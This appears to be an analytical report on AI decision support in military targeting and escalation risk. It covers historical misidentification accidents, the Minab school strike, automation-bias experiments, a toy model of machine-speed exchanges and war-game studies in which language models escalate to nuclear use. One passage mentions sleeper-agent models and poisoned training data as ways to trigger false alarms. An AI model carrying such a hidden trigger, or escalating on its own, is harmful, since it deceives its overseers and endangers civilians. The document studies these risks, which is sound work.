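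Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision before completing the required review (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant one, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). The court doesn't seem to have decided by early December, so the September ruling stands and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

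Neither ruling decides whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude could control one safely. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to stop the Pentagon from automating strikes. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. A company can keep its own model out of a weapon, but its limits constrain the Pentagon only if the other suppliers insist on similar ones.

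The dispute shows that Pentagon officials want to keep the option of letting language models fire weapons and don't want a company to decide for them, but it is weak evidence that they plan to use it. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, which its leaders can change.

### Whether decision support can be a stopping point

The clearest movement toward autonomous engagement is in the weapons themselves. Jamming led Ukrainian drone makers to add target lock, and SkyFall is testing automatic launches for its interceptors. Public evidence doesn't show a headquarters program such as Maven moving from approved strikes to automatic ones. The American programs in Manson's book, such as the autonomous jet ski, show that the United States is willing to develop autonomous weapons, but they don't show that target-suggestion software led to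 them.

Automating one task does not necessarily lead to automating another, even within the same force. Phalanx has had an automatic mode since 1980, but as far as is publicly known, navies have not gone on to let ships choose their own targets ashore. Missiles approaching a ship are easy to define and leave almost no time to decide, while targets ashore may be close to civilians and often leave more time.

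Decision support can even reduce the pressure to automate, because finding a launcher sooner can leave more time for review. A force gains little by removing human approval for strikes on fixed sites, which can usually wait. About 9,000 of the 13,000 targets American forces struck in Iran were not dynamic, so human approval could remain a stable arrangement for a large part of a major air campaign.

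Militaries are most likely to drop human approval for interceptors, whose targets carry no crew and move too fast for careful review, and for attack drones under heavy jamming. Commanders would also have strong reasons to approve attacks on mobile missile launchers in advance, because an enemy would try to jam the links to any drone hunting them, and the launchers might fire before anyone finished a review. But some launchers can carry either conventional or nuclear missiles, which makes a mistaken attack on one especially dangerous.

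## Misread data and escalation when people make the decision

Requiring a commander to approve each strike doesn't prevent a mistake if the commander relies on the same wrong information as the software. Suppose low sun on a wet tarpaulin hides the logs on a timber lorry, and a detection model labels the lorry a missile launcher. An analyst's summary repeats the label, and a planning tool uses both. The commander now has three reports of a launcher, all from one bad picture. Intelligence officers warned that morning that a launch was likely, so the reports fit what everyone expects. The lorry will reach a tunnel in eight minutes, and the commander orders the strike.

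Agreement between the reports is especially misleading when some of them copy another. If three sources are each wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong one time in 1,000. If two of them copy the third, all three are wrong one time in ten, but the commander's screen looks the same in both cases.

### Four accidents and near misses

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

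The Soviet inquiry stayed secret, so this account comes mainly from Petrov and his commander, General Yuri Votintsev, who described the incident in the 1990s. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and officers above him might also have doubted the warning. His reasoning was sensible, but it would also have led him to dismiss a real five-missile attack.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence reports had warned of Iranian F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. One crew member reported a military transponder code from the aircraft, and others told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the US Navy found from recorded data that the aircraft had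 been climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft harmless.

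Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the Vincennes as a case in which the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The Navy's findings suggest a slightly different account, in which Aegis recorded the right altitude and code but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. They misread or misreported the data, and better training in when to trust machines would not necessarily have fixed that.

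In the Patriot accidents of 2003, the system itself misidentified the aircraft. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen. Britain's board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which cut it off from the wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

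Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile. Human control was weaker in this case. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, officers ordered the launchers to be made ready without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted in 2005 that the Patriot units had faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few missiles among so many friendly aircraft, even a low rate of misclassification could make a dangerous share of alerts false, as in the earlier example of the launchers. Yet the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that might have been reasonable against a heavy missile attack.

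In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected retaliation. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it with north, an error of 107 degrees, so the departing airliner seemed to be approaching Tehran from a different direction. The operator couldn't reach his command centre, took the aircraft for a hostile target and fired without permission.

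The investigators worked for the Iranian government, whose forces had fired and which had denied responsibility for three days. A Canadian team found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack but said the official account left important questions unanswered, including why Iran had kept its airspace open.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab and its grounds. Democracy Now! reported over 170 deaths. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

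A general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's inquiry, and lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April. In October officials told colleagues they intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not seem to have published it by early December, so its findings are known only through anonymous officials.

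Those officials agree that old data was central. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had once been part of the Iranian base next door. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes satellite pictures that show separate walls and entrances by 2017 and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

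Targeting officials reportedly used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with this timeline, because an image from 2019 should have shown walls that builders had finished two years earlier. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the reviewers may not have been looking for a change.

Commanders may have had a warning even without the analyst's note. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites sources who said the databases flagged intelligence on possible Iranian targets as badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

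The inquiry reportedly also lists overreliance on AI as a contributing cause. Some Central Command personnel expected the Maven Smart System to detect old or conflicting intelligence, and it didn't. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. The company has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a person familiar with the new tools said they had already found some anomalies.

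These accounts differ on where the process failed. If nobody had connected Maven to the system that held the 2019 note, it couldn't have compared the note with the target record. But if the database already carried a warning, someone only needed to act on it. Commanders who ignored such a warning would have been taking a risk with old data, which isn't the same as trusting AI too much. Both accounts could be true, because the people who prepared the list and those who approved it may have made different mistakes.

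Faster software may have made those mistakes harder to catch. Maven helped staff do in minutes the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and the order for a massive opening attack left less time to finish the checks. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and nobody from Central Command's team reviewed the Minab site. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the command had reduced that team from ten people to one before refilling a handful of the posts.

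There is no public evidence that AI nominated the school or mistook it for a base. It is also unclear whether the military would have avoided the strike without Maven, because officers could have taken the same coordinates from the same record by hand. Lawfare argues that a deeply flawed process for choosing targets was at fault, whether or not it used AI.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports that argument. During NATO's air war over Kosovo, American forces meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but bombed the embassy instead, killing three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that several databases still listed the embassy at its old address, so checking one against another could not reveal the mistake. TRT World quotes his complaint that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin".

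### Effects on the wider conflict

Political scientists call escalation inadvertent when a deliberate act intensifies a conflict but the actor didn't expect the other side to see it as escalatory. The term can also include escalation that results from an error, and this wider sense applies to these cases.

| Case | False belief | Result | Effect on the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Five American missiles were on their way | Petrov reported a false alarm | None |
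| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An Iranian fighter was attacking | 290 people died | Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | The building was a Yugoslav arms agency | Three people died | China suspended military contacts with the United States |
| Patriot losses, 2003 | Friendly aircraft were missiles | Three airmen died | None, since both sides of each accident were allies or compatriots |
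| Flight PS752, 2020 | A hostile aircraft or missile was approaching Tehran | 176 people died | No military response |
| Minab, 2026 | The school was part of a military base | More than 150 people died | Impossible to separate from the war |

None of these errors is known to have caused another state to start a new round of fighting. The embassy bombing most clearly damaged relations between two rivals. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and many Chinese people did not believe the bombing was an accident. But China was not fighting in the war, and President Clinton apologised.

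The reasons for restraint varied. Petrov doubted the alarm and stopped it before it could lead to an order. In 1988, after nearly eight years of war with Iraq, Iran could do little against the US Navy. Some historians think Iran's leaders took the shooting down of the airliner as a sign that the United States would openly join that war, which may have encouraged them to end it. In 2020, most of the people on the airliner Iran shot down were Iranian citizens or of Iranian origin, and Washington had already decided not to respond to the missile attack on its bases.

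Any effect of the school strike at Minab is hard to isolate because the United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the same day and the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That finding concerns the strike's lawfulness, not whether it prolonged the war.

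Six well-known cases aren't enough to estimate the probability of escalation reliably. None of them involved a mistaken attack on a nuclear power's missiles, warning radars or command posts. A government that lost one of those might have only minutes to decide whether the strike was an accident or the start of a larger attack, and an apology might not arrive before it had to decide.

### Experiments on following the machine

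Real accidents can't show how often people accept or reject a machine's advice, because investigators study the cases that went wrong. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn therefore ran a survey experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while people with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much. Those with the most knowledge relied on it more appropriately.

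Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants checked an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and obstructions hid some of the features. An AI system or a human analyst then advised them, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether participants heard that it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

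| Result | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, according to the main text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Easier trials in which they followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Easier trials counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

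The paper doesn't explain why its two sets of switching rates differ, but cadets switched less often in both. The last row is the best measure of automation bias here because it covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and skill in the practice rounds. The skill adjustment matters because the public did barely better than guessing in those rounds, so they had more reason to defer to an adviser.

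Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. By the paper's lower set of rates, cadets changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent of the time after advice from one still in testing. The public's rate hardly varied with testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

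Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, but the 44 per cent figure for cadets is probably inflated. The comparison covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in roughly 258 of them. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. If all of these were real, cadets must have misidentified nearly nine in ten of those 258 aircraft at first, yet they got 77 per cent right in practice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right and kept their answer.

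If so, the results still support the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often, but they are weak evidence of algorithm aversion. The Israeli experiments that Schneier cites provide separate evidence of it.

The cadets may owe their better results to military training, education about AI, or both. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations because they compared existing groups three years apart, and the public had become more familiar with AI in between. Only 45 per cent of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, for a tiny course bonus. The cadets were students working alone, with no lives at stake.

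The advice was also wrong about half the time. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate, because they stop expecting mistakes. An officer who has seen software succeed 500 times in a row might therefore be less careful than a cadet in this experiment.

The artillery targeter in Manson's book, who went from distrusting the software to clicking "accept, accept, accept", seems to fit that pattern. But his account doesn't include how many of the accepted targets were wrong. If nearly all were right, accepting most of them was reasonable. It is more worrying that he apparently had little to check them against, whereas a cadet in the easier trials could compare the wing with a guide. GZERO Media reports that Manson thinks the pace of the process is quietly eroding the ability to verify targets.

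### What a human check can catch

A reviewer with some training and enough time can usually catch an error that is visible on the screen, such as logs on the back of a supposed missile launcher. The disputed 20-second checks in Israel may not have allowed enough time. Knowledge from outside the system can also help, as when Petrov asked himself whether an American attack would begin with only five missiles.

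A reviewer can't tell that a record is old if nothing on the screen gives its date or shows the site as it is now. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that people reviewing outdated information about Minab would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite pictures. Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University who studies military targeting, told Democracy Now! that half an hour of drone footage that morning would have shown parents dropping their daughters off at school.

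Approval can't correct a missed threat either, because there is no alert to review. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar had not detected the drone, and a loudspeaker had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Soldiers had stopped sheltering by the time the drone hit. The West Point experiment didn't test this kind of error, since participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer.

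A force has time for checks on fixed targets that would be impossible against an incoming missile. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target files describe buildings whose use has changed. Reviewers who only reread the files will approve nearly all 20, however carefully they read. If finding and studying a recent image takes 30 minutes per site, 50 analysts could check all 1,000 sites in ten hours. If the database already marks 200 records as out of date, they could check those first in two hours.

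## Where automation in the kill chain raises the risk of escalation

Aboard the Vincennes and at Minab, a mistake led to an attack, and people on the other side then decided how to respond. In a flash war, machines would respond without waiting for people to decide. This could happen only if both sides had machines that were allowed to fire without human approval and that reacted to each other's actions. The exchange would also have to move faster than people could intervene, and not be stopped first by something else, such as empty magazines or an automatic pause.

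### Whether fielded weapons meet the conditions

Automatic firing is the easiest condition to meet, because dozens of countries already have defensive weapons with an automatic mode.

Automated defensive weapons mostly don't react to one another. A Phalanx gun fires at missiles heading for its ship and its shells land in the sea, so a Phalanx on an enemy ship has nothing to shoot at. For an exchange to continue, one side's systems have to classify the other side's automatic fire as an attack.

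Harpy, a munition that attacks radars, could contribute to a limited form of automated escalation. Suppose a Harpy dives at an air-defence radar, and a second battery automatically switches on its own radar to shoot the Harpy down. Another Harpy overhead detects the new signal and attacks, which causes a third radar to switch on. This loop could run without anyone approving a shot, but it would hit only radars and would end when the attacker had no Harpys left in the area.

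For automation to cause a wider war, militaries would have to give it broader permission to fire. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if several combatants have policies of automatic retaliation, an accident or false alarm could become a full-scale war before people intervene. No public evidence shows that any two rivals have such policies towards each other. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) suggests that automatic exchanges could start when unmanned aircraft or submarines meet, or when software responds to a cyber attack. Cyber operations most resemble stock trading, because they aren't slowed by a missile's flight time.

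Physical weapons can fire only until their ammunition runs out. According to the newsletter article *Conventional Long-range Strike, Defense, and Strategic Effects*, the United States reportedly used more than 200 interceptors against Iran in twelve days in 2025, and Israel probably used more than 100. Running out of interceptors would end the automatic firing but not necessarily the war, because a side without them has more reason to bomb the other's launchers.

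Harvard's Belfer Center describes automated warnings that can pause engagements when they detect risk factors, the way circuit breakers pause trading on a stock market. But a force that paused alone would be exposed to missiles already on their way, so each side would want the other to pause first.

### A toy model of the exchange

A toy model, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on speed. Suppose each hostile action draws *g* responses on average, each round takes a time *t*, and people stop the exchange after a time *H*. Starting from one action, the number of actions in the last round is

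*g*^(*H*/*t*)

counting only full rounds.

| Illustrative case | *g* | *t* | *H* | Full rounds | Actions in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exchange | 1.5 | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 30 | About 192,000 |
| The same, but machines respond less often | 0.9 | 10 seconds | 5 minutes | 30 | 0.04 (it dies out) |
| Automatic, plus a shell's 75-second flight | 1.5 | 85 seconds | 5 minutes | 3 | 3.4 |
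| People approve each strike | 1.5 | 22 minutes | 5 minutes | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but governments take an hour to step in | 1.5 | 22 minutes | 1 hour | 2 | 2.3 |
| People approve each strike with faster software | 1.5 | 2 minutes | 1 hour | 30 | About 192,000 |

In the first case, the two sides would run out of weapons before people intervened. If they had 300 missiles between them, they would fire the last one after about two minutes. With a 22-minute cycle, about as long as the Project Convergence chain took before the Army sped it up, people would intervene before the first response.

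Speed matters only if *g* is above 1, because below that the exchange dies out however fast it runs. A rule that machines may fire only at weapons in flight keeps *g* low, because shooting down a missile gives the other side's machines nothing new to attack. In a real conflict, *g* would change from round to round as each side lost weapons and sensors.

The last case involves no autonomous weapons. Officers approve every strike, but software has cut the kill chain to two minutes, and the two governments need an hour to learn what is happening and order a halt. The exchange goes through as many rounds of strikes as in the fully automatic case. Officers can refuse to fire when something seems wrong, while a machine would keep applying its rule, so *g* would probably fall. Still, if local commanders are allowed to retaliate on their own authority, decision support could produce much of the speed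 that people fear from autonomous weapons.

### Finding and tracking missile launchers

Better surveillance can make a crisis more dangerous before anyone fires. A country that keeps nuclear missiles on lorries relies on its enemy not finding them all. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming first strike is nearly impossible today partly because the attacker doesn't know where every launcher and submarine is. If software could track them, their owner might fear losing its missiles and use them early, even if the software made no mistakes.

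Small improvements in tracking could greatly increase an attacker's chance of destroying all of a country's mobile launchers. Suppose the country has 20 launchers, the attacker destroys every one it finds, and its chance of finding each is independent of the others. If that chance is 90 per cent, the attacker finds all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it finds them all about 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, about 82 per cent of the time. The country doesn't know how likely the attacker is to find each launcher, and may assume the chance is high.

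The same technologies can also protect launchers. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) argues that persistent tracking could weaken deterrence and set off an arms race, but it also describes new ways to deceive an enemy and improvements in communications and attack warning. The United States failed to find all of Iran's launchers, which suggests that finding every launcher is still very hard, even against a weaker opponent.

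Governments are acting on the concern anyway. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in hunting mobile missiles, and warned that a country can offset better tracking by building more missiles. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that China is adding about 350 missile silos. However, experts disagree about why, and silos protect missiles poorly against a first strike. CSIS finds a more consistent concern about survivability in Chinese writings.

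American forces have a similar problem. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, writes that the Army's and Marines' new mobile launchers may not survive. So in a Pacific crisis, both sides could be hunting each other's launchers, and each would have a reason to fire before it lost its own.

### False alarms

In the toy model, software that mislabels a timber lorry as a missile launcher could cause the first hostile action. Whether anything follows depends on *g*, which in turn depends on what the other side's people and machines may do in response.

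An enemy or a third party could also cause a false alarm on purpose. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists false sensor data, corrupted training data and "sleeper agents", which are models altered to behave normally in tests and differently when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have seen these failures in experiments but not in war. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi warns that someone could fabricate a nuclear threat, and she recommends an air gap (no electronic connection) between early-warning systems and launch commands. A false alarm could then cause a launch only if a person acted on it.

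### Less time to decide

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that a war at machine speed would be dangerous because sustained thinking helps countries step back from nuclear use, but that autonomous systems might also give them more time. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* adds that an opaque AI recommendation can bias a leader towards acting. A recommendation to strike a launcher within eight minutes makes waiting look like a choice to let it escape.

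### War games with language models

A language model could influence the decision more directly by drafting options or recommending one. Researchers have tested this in simulations, with conflicting results.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is the best-known early study. In each simulation, one of five models played all eight countries over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. Every model escalated at first, and some runs ended in nuclear use. Newer models have replaced all five, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

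In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Separately, telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

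One model and ten runs per setting are limited support for that conclusion, and the simulated countries still escalated somewhat. The score also didn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that always gave way would have scored well.

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) also makes the early findings look less general. In its three English-language scenarios, models escalated only once in more than 700 valid decisions. They took more risks when they faced losses, but rarely extreme risks.

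In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) got very different results by making models play each other over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew this was an accident.

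| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% of games | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model has 14 entries in these percentages because it also played one game against itself. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents that made already extreme moves worse, so Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. No model made a concession, even when losing. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, which in the toy model would mean a higher *g*.

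GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. The deadline was the turn on which defeat became final, not a limit on how long the model could think, so this result isn't evidence about the time pressure that a fast kill chain creates. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Every game had a winner, which may have discouraged concessions.

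The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and ran every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers but a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent.

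This is far less nuclear use than in Payne's games, partly because a model that gives a single answer has only one chance to use nuclear weapons. His games averaged about 16 turns, so a model that used them on 2 per cent of turns would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games. That is still well below the 64 to 86 per cent in his games, so the use of different models, or the way rivals provoked each other, probably mattered too.

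The models' inconsistency could be as much of a problem for a headquarters as their aggression. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and 24 per cent of the questions received both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. If two officers asked the same model the same question, one could therefore get a nuclear threat and the other a diplomatic option. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

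Changing the country the models advised affected their answers more than adding sentences about an existential threat and a nuclear option. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. The language that models reason in can also affect their answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models the same history of nine escalating rounds and asked for the tenth move. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

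Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark included human players, so they can't show whether officials would be more restrained than the models. In an earlier simulation of a US–China crisis, which Payne cites, models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts. But in the first round of a Taiwan simulation in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), a human participant and some models chose the same fairly mild option, sending ships through the Taiwan Strait, while other models chose exercises with allies.

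These studies show that a model's advice depends heavily on the set-up. They don't show what would happen if a trained staff used the model. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. That commitment doesn't cover the summaries and options those people receive.

### Firing and checking the damage

At the engage step, the danger is an automatic exchange of fire. The toy model suggests that the rules for firing matter as much as the speed. Ukrainian interceptors can destroy Russian drones without raising *g* above 1, because destroying a drone doesn't trigger another launch. If future drones automatically attacked the radar or launcher behind each interceptor, the exchange could start to sustain itself. People could then stop new launches, but not drones that had already lost their radio links.

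The assess step gets little attention, although Blanchard and Bruun include damage assessment among the uses of decision support. If a force strikes a launcher as a limited warning and software mistakes the wreck for an intact vehicle, the commander may order a second strike. The other side might have accepted one strike but could take the second as the start of a campaign. The opposite error is also dangerous, because a commander who wrongly believes the enemy's launchers are gone may take risks that invite a missile attack.

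| Step | How it could cause escalation | Does it need an autonomous weapon? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and track | Fear of losing nuclear missiles to a first strike | No | Rising investment and Chinese concern, but no known nuclear use |
| Fix | A false alarm or mistaken identity | No | Real accidents, none known to have started a new round of fighting |
| Target | Less time to decide and poor advice | No | Conflicting simulations |
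| Engage | Machines respond to each other | Yes, on both sides | Automatic modes in service, but no known exchange of this kind |
| Assess | An unnecessary second strike, or overconfidence | No | No known case |

### Whether attention went to the wrong step

Automation can cause escalation without autonomous weapons at every step of the kill chain except engagement, yet these weapons have dominated public debate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support software has escaped scrutiny because officials assume that it preserves human judgment, but they say it narrows the options before a person sees them. They want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to cover decision-support software.

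Blanchard and Bruun, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also find that policy debate focuses mostly on autonomous weapons, which act in one phase of targeting, while decision support affects several phases. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a member of a UN advisory body on AI, writes on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that AI in targeting decisions could affect "far more lives" than autonomous weapons.

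Much of this case concerns harm to civilians, which is a different problem from escalation between states. Viveros Álvarez writes about wrongly chosen targets, and Blanchard and Bruun leave security issues out of their comparison. Strikes on a long list of mistaken targets in Gaza could kill thousands of people without drawing another state into the war. Conversely, no one died when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, yet President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike only ten minutes before it was due.

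Of the three publications, only the IAPS memo makes escalation central to its case, and its evidence comes from simulated nuclear crises. The argument that debate has neglected decision support is therefore strong for civilian harm but much less certain for escalation. The tracking of nuclear launchers probably supports the escalation argument better than language models do, because it depends on how governments already behave.

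Defenders of the flash war warnings can reply that the warnings were about future weapons. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre called war at superhuman speed a "possible vision" and asked how anyone would end such a war. If he thinks such a war is decades away, its absence in 2026 doesn't refute him. Not every early writer overlooked decision support, either; *A Stable Nuclear Future?* discussed Project Maven in 2019.

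The warnings may also have helped prevent what they described. The Pentagon's senior review may have delayed some autonomous weapons, and public pressure may have made companies and officers more cautious. These effects are hard to test because cost and unreliable software would also have caused delays. Autonomy is still spreading, as in the newer Ukrainian and Russian drones.

A short record also provides little evidence about rare events. Navies have had automatic guns since 1980, and no flash war is known to have happened in the 46 years since. Even if those years were all equally good tests, they would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual risk above about 6 per cent. At 6 per cent a year, the chance of at least one flash war over 20 years is about 71 per cent. Most of those years were poor tests because two forces with automatic weapons rarely faced each other in a crisis.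 However, this argument can't show that the risk is high, because it could be used to defend almost any warning.

### What the war with Iran can show

The 2026 war is the largest known test of AI decision support, and public accounts describe no automatic exchange that moved too fast for the people in charge to control. *The First AI War* (2026), a column reposted by QOSHE, describes attacks "faster than 'the speed of thought'". But a fast kill chain on one side isn't enough to cause a flash war, and Iran seems to have had nothing comparable to Maven. The war also began with a planned attack by the United States and Israel, so machines reacting to each other can't explain how it started.

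The imbalance limits what the war can show about escalation. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its missiles couldn't reach the American mainland. It could keep attacking American forces in the region, but it had few ways to answer a large attack with a larger one. If some of its launchers had carried nuclear missiles, the American hunt for launchers would have given Iran's leaders a strong reason to fire before losing the rest.

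The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and automatic defences, and each is trying to find the other's launchers more quickly, so a war between them would not have this imbalance.
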